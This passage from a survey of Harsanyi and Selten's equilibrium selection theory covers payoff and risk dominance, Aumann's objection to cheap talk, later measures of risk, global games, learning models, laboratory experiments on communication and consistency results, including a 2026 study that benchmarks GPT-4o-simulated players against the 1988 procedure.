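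The argument depends on the payoff of 3 for hunting hare while the other hunts stag. Suppose each hunter's payoff falls by 1.5 whenever the other chooses Stag. Both then get 2.5 at the Stag equilibrium and 2 at the Hare equilibrium, and a hunter who chooses Hare against Stag gets 1.5. Each must still be at least 2/3 confident that the other will choose Stag to choose it too, so Hare remains risk-dominant. But a hunter who intends to choose Hare now prefers the other to do the same and has no motive to promise Stag, so the promise is credible. Aumann's objection defeats the appeal to communication in some games where the two criteria conflict, including the standard stag hunt, but not in all. According to *Pre-play Communications and Credibility*, an experimental test of the argument, Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin accepted its logic in 1996 but suspected that talk would lead people to the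 efficient outcome anyway.

In the postscript, Harsanyi and Selten conceded that players cannot generally be expected to implement payoff dominance unless it is "part of the rationality concept they are using" from the start, since free communication might not help. Anyone who considers payoff dominance essential to rational play must therefore include it in the definition of rationality. This makes the theory consistent, but it gives up on deriving payoff dominance from what is rational for each player separately. In the stag hunt, a hunter who doubts that the other accepts this definition still has reason to choose Hare.

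### An agreement that two of three players would abandon

If all the players together can act on a common interest, smaller groups can presumably do so too, and their interests may conflict with those of the whole group. In Van Damme's three-player example, player 3 can either stop the game, which gives everyone 1, or let players 1 and 2 choose simultaneously between X and Y. If both choose X, all three players get 2. If both choose Y, players 1 and 2 get 3 each and player 3 gets nothing. If their choices differ, nobody gets anything.

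In one equilibrium, player 3 continues and the others choose X. All three players prefer it to the equilibrium in which player 3 stops. But once player 3 has continued, players 1 and 2 can both gain by switching together to Y, and player 3 can no longer respond. The same problem arises if all three move simultaneously, because players 1 and 2 could arrange the switch in secret.

The 1988 method selects an equilibrium in which everyone gets 1, although another equilibrium would give everyone 2. Players 1 and 2 form a cell, so Harsanyi and Selten first solve the part of the game played by those two, where Y payoff-dominates X. Player 3 would then get nothing by continuing, and so stops. Applying payoff dominance to a part of the game rules out the equilibrium that it would favour in the game as a whole. Harsanyi and Selten had pointed out this tension themselves.

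Other theorists have tried to allow for joint deviations in the definition of equilibrium. In Aumann's strong equilibrium of 1959, no group of players can deviate in a way that benefits all its members. Many games have none, including the prisoner's dilemma, where both players would gain by jointly abandoning the only Nash equilibrium. The coalition-proof equilibrium, which Douglas Bernheim, Bezalel Peleg and Michael Whinston proposed in 1987, must withstand only joint deviations that are themselves stable against further deviations by smaller groups. It exists in every two-player game but not in every game with more players, and another equilibrium may still payoff-dominate it. Van Damme prefers Nash's approach of modelling negotiations as moves in the game.

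### Dividing a dollar

Payoff dominance matters less in bargaining over a fixed sum, because no division of the whole sum is better for both sides than another. Suppose two players bargain over a dollar and player 1 has an outside option worth A. Harsanyi and Selten's solution gives player 1 the larger of 1/2 and √A, and player 2 gets the rest. An option worth 1/4 or less therefore has no effect. If A is 0.36, player 1 gets 0.60. If player 1 receives 0.36 when there is no agreement, the Nash bargaining solution would divide the remaining 0.64 equally, so player 1 would get 0.68.

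The square root comes from the prior for comparing two divisions. Suppose each player names a division, both get nothing if the two differ, and player 1 can take A instead of naming one. Naming a division that gives player 1 a share x is better than taking A only if player 2 names the same division with a probability above A/x. Under the uniform distribution of beliefs, player 1 meets this condition with probability 1 − A/x. Player 2, whose share would be 1 − x, therefore favours the division with the largest value of (1 − A/x)(1 − x), which occurs at x = √A. If A is below 1/4 and the divisions are close to equal, player 1 always prefers naming one of them to taking A. The option then has no effect on the calculation, and the equal division is selected because it has the largest product of shares.

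The theory also gives plausible results in some other markets. If a seller has one object worth nothing to the seller and 1 to each potential buyer, the price is 1/2 with one buyer and 3/5 with two. When firms decide simultaneously whether to enter a market, those with the lowest entry costs enter, as many as can do so profitably.

Other results are harder to interpret. In 1991 Güth and Selten studied the sale of an artwork that might be a forgery, where only the seller knows whether it is genuine. The price jumps at some values of the model's parameters, and they admitted they had no plausible intuitive explanation for this. Van Damme and Güth found a similar jump in a model of workers who use education to signal their productivity. When unproductive workers are rare, the model has one smallest formation, and all workers choose the same education. Once unproductive workers are common enough,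 the model has two smallest formations, and risk dominance selects an equilibrium in which productive workers choose a different level of education from unproductive ones.

### The influence of small mistakes

Because every action has the same minimum probability, the solution can depend on how many times the description of a game lists an action. In one of van Damme's examples, player 2's choice depends on which of two mistakes player 1 is more likely to make. Player 2 prepares for whichever mistake is listed twice, because the duplicate doubles its probability. Harsanyi and Selten do merge duplicate actions, but only after adding the mistakes, by which time the probabilities have already changed.

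Mistakes can also bring back equilibria that a standard argument excludes. Many textbooks simplify a game by deleting dominated strategies, then any that become dominated as a result, and so on. Van Damme's *On dominance solvable games and equilibrium selection theories* (1990) showed that the 1988 solution can differ from the single outcome this procedure leaves. The table gives the row player's payoffs in his simplest example, and the other player's payoffs follow the same pattern.

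| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **P** | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Q** | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| **R** | 0 | 2 | 1 |

P never does better than Q and does worse when the opponent plays Q, so both players delete P. With P gone, Q never does better than R and does worse when the opponent plays R, so they delete Q as well. Only R remains, and it gives each player a payoff of 1.

The 1988 method selects the Q equilibrium, which gives each player 2. Suppose the other player means to choose Q but chooses P and R by mistake with probability ε each. Replying with Q then earns 3ε + 2(1 − 2ε) = 2 − ε, while replying with R earns 2(1 − 2ε) + ε = 2 − 3ε. Q is now the only best reply to Q, so the Q equilibrium is strict and therefore a candidate. It payoff-dominates the R equilibrium and remains the solution however small ε becomes.

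The discrepancy arises because Harsanyi and Selten add mistakes before comparing equilibria, and the mistakes make some equilibria strict that were not strict before. Payoff dominance is not the cause, even though risk dominance would favour R in this game. Van Damme showed this with a four-strategy game in which the mistakes have the same effect. Risk dominance alone selects an equilibrium worth 3 to each player there, while successive deletion leaves one worth 1.

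How far this counts against the theory depends on the merits of successive deletion, and game theorists disagree about those. In the table, the only reason to prefer Q to P is that the other player might choose Q. The next round deletes Q, and P and Q do equally well against the strategies that remain, so the reason for deleting P has disappeared. Van Damme had criticised the procedure for this reason himself.

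### The rival approach of Kohlberg and Mertens

In 1986 Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens made successive deletion a requirement of their theory, which looks for stable sets of equilibria. They required a solution of a game to contain a solution of any smaller game formed by deleting a dominated strategy. Harsanyi and Selten discussed this rival theory in the last chapter of their book.

Successive deletion supports forward induction, which Harsanyi and Selten's postulates rule out. Van Damme analysed a game that shows this conflict and can be described as a variant of the battle of the sexes. The woman first decides whether to take an outside option, which gives each partner 2 and ends the game. If she declines, each partner chooses an event. She gets 3 and he gets 1 if they meet at her favourite, and she gets 1 and he gets 4 if they meet at his. If they choose different events, both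 get 0.

In Kohlberg and Mertens's approach, each of the woman's plans covers the whole game. If she declines the 2 and then goes to the man's favourite event, she earns at most 1, so accepting the 2 dominates that plan. Once that plan is deleted, a man who sees her decline must expect her to go to her own favourite event, so he goes there too. Declining therefore gives her 3, which is better than accepting the 2.

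Harsanyi and Selten split the woman into two agents. The agent who chooses the event never has the option of taking 2, so going to the man's event is not dominated for that agent. The choice of events forms a cell, which Harsanyi and Selten solve first. The products of the deviation losses are 3 × 1 = 3 at her event and 1 × 4 = 4 at his, so his event is risk-dominant. The woman therefore expects only 1 from going on, and she takes the 2.

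The disagreement comes from the standard form. When van Damme applied the 1988 method to a table of the woman's complete plans, without splitting her into agents, the method removed the dominated plan and selected the equilibrium in which she declines the 2 and both players go to her event. The method can therefore give different solutions for two descriptions of the same choices, which Kohlberg and Mertens's approach does not allow.

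## Harsanyi's 1995 theory and later tests of the two criteria

Seven years after the book appeared, Harsanyi gave up payoff dominance, the criterion that he and Selten had ranked first. In *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (1995), he proposed selecting the equilibrium most likely to emerge, without comparing the equilibria's payoffs.

### The most probable equilibrium

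Harsanyi first measures the strength of each player's incentive to use each strategy. From these measures he estimates a theoretical probability that each Nash equilibrium will be the outcome, and the solution is the equilibrium with the highest probability. In August 1995 he published a companion paper, *A New Theory of Equilibrium Selection for Games with Incomplete Information*, on games in which players lack some information about each other.

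The 1988 method compares equilibria in pairs, while the new theory compares all of them at once. This rules out cycles like the one in which A risk-dominates B, B risk-dominates C and C risk-dominates A. Equilibria can still tie in probability, and the three in that game must tie because they differ only in their labels, so a theory based on the game's structure has to give them the same probability. Harsanyi's definition applies when one equilibrium is the most probable, and he discusses the other cases separately.

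*Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) quotes Harsanyi as saying that he would now "use only risk dominance as choice criterion among different equilibria". Harsanyi attributed the change to Aumann's argument that a promise to choose Stag conveys no information. *Strong Stackelberg reasoning in symmetric games* (Pulford, Colman and Lawrence, 2014) reports that he acknowledged that payoff dominance does not give a player a reason for choosing.

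Harsanyi's 1995 theory makes no use of payoff dominance, so some later texts are mistaken when they describe it as putting risk dominance first and payoff dominance second. The difference matters when two equilibria are equally risky. Suppose that Hare yields 1.5 against Hare and 2.5 against Stag, with the other payoffs of the stag hunt unchanged. A hunter who deviates alone then loses 1.5 at either equilibrium, so neither risk-dominates the other. Payoff dominance as a second criterion would select the Stag equilibrium, where each hunter gets 4, but Harsanyi's theory cannot break the tie this way.

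In the standard stag hunt, where Hare is risk-dominant, giving up payoff dominance changes the solution from Stag to Hare. Aumann's argument alone does not justify selecting Hare, because Stag is still better for a hunter who is confident enough that the other will choose it too.

### Other measures of risk

Güth and Kalkofen had already replaced risk dominance with a transitive relation in 1989. They define a player's resistance to leaving one equilibrium for another as the highest probability with which everyone else could play the second equilibrium's strategies before the player would want to switch. In the stag hunt, a hunter's resistance to leaving Hare for Stag is 2/3, and the resistance to leaving Stag for Hare is 1/3. Güth and Kalkofen combine the players' resistances into one number for each pair of equilibria, then select the equilibrium that players least resist moving to, which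 in the stag hunt is Hare. Van Damme considers the theory incomplete because theorists can combine the resistances in several ways, and the choice can change the solution.

In 1995, Selten used axioms to derive one way of combining them. His result covers games in which each player has two strategies, two strict equilibria have no strategy in common, and the advantage of one strategy over the other varies linearly with the probabilities of the other players' choices. With two players, his measure ranks the equilibria in the same order as the product of deviation losses, but with more players the rankings can differ. Harsanyi and Selten had thus each proposed a different replacement for the general theory's measure of risk.

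### Small errors about the payoffs

Hans Carlsson and van Damme arrived at risk dominance in 1993 without assuming a prior over the two equilibria. In their model, the hunters know the payoffs only approximately. Suppose Hare yields x against Hare and x + 1 against Stag, while Stag still yields 4 against Stag and 0 against Hare. The standard stag hunt has x = 2. The hunters initially consider every value of x between −1 and 4 equally likely, and each then privately observes x with a small error. Whatever the other hunter does, Hare is better if x is above 3 and Stag is better if x is below 0.

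When one hunter observes almost exactly 3, the other is about equally likely to have observed a higher or a lower number, and will choose Hare after observing a higher one. The chance that the other chooses Stag is therefore at most 1/2. Stag earns at most 2 on average and Hare earns at least 3, so the first hunter should choose Hare, even at slightly lower observations. Both hunters can work this out and repeat the argument from a lower starting point.

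Let a be the probability that the other hunter chooses Stag. Stag earns 4a and Hare earns x + a, so Hare is better if x is greater than 3a. At each step down from x = 3, a is at most 1/2, so the argument continues until x reaches 1.5. A parallel argument works upwards from x = 0. At each step a is at least 1/2, so Stag is better as long as x is below 1.5. The hunters therefore switch from Stag to Hare at an observation of 1.5, the value at which the two equilibria have equal products of deviation losses. At x = 1.6 both choose Hare and get 1.6 each, although both would get 4 at the Stag equilibrium.

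The errors can be arbitrarily small. Suppose they never exceed 0.01 and one hunter observes 2. This hunter knows that x is between 1.99 and 2.01, and therefore that both choosing Stag would be an equilibrium. But the other hunter may have observed 2.02, and would then have to allow that the first may have observed 2.04, and so on. After fifty steps, the chain reaches 3, where Hare becomes the better choice whatever the other hunter does. A hunter's choice after observing 2 therefore depends on what the hunters would do at values of x that both know to be false.

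The selection also depends on the kind of uncertainty. Van Damme and Carlsson contrast this model with one in which each hunter independently has a small chance of meeting an exceptionally valuable hare. If that chance is small enough, there is an equilibrium in which hunters choose Stag unless they meet such a hare, and another in which they always choose Hare. Independent uncertainty therefore does not settle which equilibrium to select. Van Damme and Carlsson conclude that the choice between the two models must depend on the context. Harsanyi and Selten had adopted endogenous expectations so that the solution would not depend on context.

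### Populations that learn

Risk dominance also emerges in models whose players do not reason about each other. In 1993 Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob published one such model, and Peyton Young published another. In both, people in a population play a game repeatedly, adapt to what others have been doing and occasionally experiment or make a mistake.

If 30 hunters all choose Hare, roughly 20 must switch by accident at about the same time before Stag becomes the better reply. If they all choose Stag, roughly 10 such switches make Hare better. When accidents are rare, 20 at once are far less likely than 10, so the population spends nearly all its time at Hare. These models belong to Nash's mass-action interpretation, and they can't be used to advise a rational player who plays once. The result also depends on how people meet and learn. In 1996 Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo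 published a model with random matching that selects the efficient equilibrium.

### Disagreement with three players

The different approaches to risk give the same result in games with two players and two strategies, but can differ once there is a third player. Suppose that each of three players can take a safe payoff of 0.35 or choose a risky action, which pays 1 if all three choose it and nothing otherwise. Harsanyi and Selten's prior gives each player a 0.65 chance of choosing the risky action. The chance that a player's two opponents both choose it is 0.65 squared, or about 0.42, so the risky action has a higher expected payoff than the safe one and the risky equilibrium is risk-dominant.

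Players who observe the safe payoff with small errors make the opposite choice. A player whose observation is exactly at the point where players switch actions is equally likely to have the lowest, middle or highest of the three observations. The other two both choose the risky action only if they have both observed lower safe payoffs, which has probability 1/3. Since 0.35 is more than 1/3, the player should take the safe payoff.

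Van Damme and Carlsson compared four methods on a class of games that includes this one. The table gives the threshold that the safe action's payoff must exceed for each method to select it, in games where the risky action succeeds only if every player chooses it.

| Method | 2 players | 3 players | 10 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Güth's rule of 1990 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Risk dominance (1988) | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
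| Small errors about payoffs | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Güth and Kalkofen's resistance | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.002 |

The methods differ in how a player believes the others' choices are connected. Güth's rule reduces the game to two players on the assumption that all the others act alike, so the number of players makes no difference, which van Damme and Carlsson find counterintuitive. Under Güth and Kalkofen's criterion, a player in effect chooses the best action given that each of the others independently takes the risky action with probability 1/2. The chance that all the others take it is 1/4 if there are two of them and 1/512 if there are nine.

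Van Damme also notes that when errors are small, the noisy-payoff model selects the risky equilibrium in games of this kind only if a certain sum is positive. The sum adds up each player's change in payoff as the players switch from safe to risky one at a time. Here the first and second players to switch each lose 0.35 and the third gains 0.65, so the sum is −0.05.

### Experiments on communication

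Aumann's argument implies that messages should help players reach the efficient equilibrium only if a player who intends to play safe would not benefit from the other player taking the risk. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, tested this with 160 people at the University of Manchester. Each played one of two games for ten rounds, against a different opponent each time. In half of the sessions, both players first announced what they intended to do, but they were not bound by it.

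In both games, each player earned 1,000 points if both took the risky action, and a player who took it alone earned nothing. In the first game, the safe action always earned 800, so a player who intended to choose it did not care what the other did. In the second, the safe action earned 700 if the other player also chose it and 900 if the other took the risk, so every player had a reason to encourage the other to take the risk.

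Without announcements, pairs reached the efficient equilibrium in 2% of cases in the first game and 5.5% in the second. With announcements, the rates were 70% and 18.5%. Players made similar announcements in the two games, but when both had announced the risky action, more than 96% of the choices that followed in the first game were risky, compared with fewer than half in the second. The slightly greater confidence in the other player that the second game requires (0.875 instead of 0.80) is unlikely to explain this gap, because behaviour in the two games did not differ significantly when players could not communicate.

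Charness obtained a very different result with 252 participants in Barcelona. In his stag hunts, both players got 90 at the efficient equilibrium and 70 at the safe one. A player who chose the safe action while the other took the risk got 80, so Aumann's argument applied. The player who took the risk alone got 50, 10 or 0, depending on the version. In each round, one player in each pair could send a written message stating an intention.

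When senders wrote the message before choosing an action, 95% of messages announced the risky action, and pairs reached the efficient equilibrium in 86% of cases. Without messages, they reached it in 13% to 21% of cases, depending on the version. Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma to check whether people simply felt bound by what they had written. There, 79% of senders said they would cooperate, but only 12% of those who said so kept their word.

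The order in which senders chose their action and message made a large difference. Joseph Farrell had suggested in 1988 that Aumann's argument is compelling if players choose the action first, but less clear if the message comes first. When Charness made senders commit to an action before writing, much of the benefit of communication disappeared. In the working-paper version, *Pre-play Communications and Credibility*, he reported that results with this order were statistically indistinguishable from those without messages.

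It is not clear why messages worked so much better in Barcelona than in Manchester. Clark and colleagues let both players make announcements in Manchester, while Charness let only one do so in Barcelona, but an earlier experiment suggests that this difference should have made messages work better in Manchester. Charness reports that Russell Cooper and colleagues (1992), using the game with the constant safe payoff of 800, found efficient play in 53% of later rounds with one-way messages and 90% with two-way messages.

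The sessions without messages support Harsanyi's decision to rely on risk dominance, at least as a prediction of what people do. His reason for the decision has less support as an account of behaviour, because messages increased efficient play in both Manchester and Barcelona, even in games where Aumann's argument implies they should have no effect.

### How well the criteria predict choices

People coordinate easily in some games where the two criteria agree. If two players each get 2 when both choose High, 1 when both choose Low and nothing otherwise, High is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. Pulford and colleagues cite an experiment in which more than 96% of players coordinated on High. They propose that people choose as if the other player would anticipate their choice and make the best reply to it. This reasoning leads to High here, but it also leads to Stag in the stag hunt, so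 it does not explain the safe play that Clark and Charness observed.

Players may fail to coordinate even when both criteria select the same equilibrium. In *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium which Is Neither Payoff Nor Risk Dominant?*, Keser and Vogt studied a two-player, two-strategy game with two strict equilibria. One equilibrium was both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, yet only half of the subjects chose its strategy. Keser and Vogt proposed a modified version of risk dominance to account for this.

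In *An Experiment on Forward versus Backward Induction*, Balkenborg and Nagel (2015) compared the 1988 theory with Kohlberg and Mertens's strategic stability. They used a game with an outside option, in which forward induction conflicts with backward reasoning from a risk-dominant equilibrium. Their data fitted Harsanyi and Selten's solution much better than strategic stability. They add that fairness and limited reasoning also seem to have influenced the players.

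In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) tested a slightly modified version of the 1988 selection procedure on a much larger scale. They generated 883,320 games in which two players each choose a whole number and may earn a bonus that depends on both choices. They drew 1,500 of these at random and analysed the choices of 4,249 people, about three per game. They used the procedure mainly as a benchmark for simulated players based on the language model GPT-4o. They gave the model instructions representing different depths of strategic reasoning, in proportions fitted to an earlier experiment.

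Manning and Horton assumed that people follow the selected equilibrium 80% of the time and choose at random otherwise, so that no choice had a probability of zero. On average, the simulated players assigned the observed choices 1.38 times as much probability as the selected equilibria did and 1.22 times as much as a uniform guess did. This implies that guessing uniformly predicted the choices about 13% better than the selected equilibria did. The simulated players' ratio was 1.48 against a cognitive hierarchy model, in which people reason to different depths and expect others to reason less deeply than they do.

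The procedure did poorly at predicting how people play an unfamiliar game, but this result is only partly a test of equilibrium selection. In 467 of the games, a single symmetric equilibrium left nothing to select, so any error there comes from assuming equilibrium play. The data also came from first attempts by people recruited online, whereas Harsanyi and Selten were describing ideally rational players.

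### Selection and consistency

Henk Norde and co-authors (1996) raised a different kind of objection to every theory that selects one equilibrium. If some players are committed to the strategies that a theory prescribes for them, the remaining players face a smaller game. Consistency requires that the theory's original prescriptions for these remaining players also be a solution of the smaller game.

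This rules out selection, although it sounds harmless. In one example, a warden joins the stag hunt, moves at the same time as the hunters, and either does nothing or offers a bonus of 3 to each hunter who chooses Hare. The warden gets 1 for doing nothing if both hunters choose Hare, 1 for offering the bonus if at least one chooses Stag, and 0 otherwise. If the warden were certain to offer the bonus, both hunters would choose Hare, and the warden would do better to do nothing. If both hunters chose Stag, the warden would offer the bonus, and they would no longer want Stag. The only equilibrium, even with mixed strategies, is for the warden to do nothing and both hunters to choose Hare.

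A theory that selects an equilibrium in every game must select this one. Once the warden is committed to doing nothing, the hunters face the ordinary stag hunt, so consistency makes Hare a solution there. If the warden can reward Stag instead, and the warden's own payoffs are changed to match, the only equilibrium has both hunters choosing Stag. Consistency therefore makes Stag a solution of the stag hunt too.

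Norde and his co-authors proved that for any equilibrium of any game, there is a larger game that contains the original and has only that equilibrium. So a consistent theory must accept all Nash equilibria if it always gives some solution and accepts every payoff-maximising choice in one-player games. The result also rules out refinements such as trembling-hand perfection. Harsanyi and Selten avoid the conflict by imposing a weaker requirement that applies only to cells. The two hunters are not a cell in the game with the warden, because the bonus can change which action is best for them.
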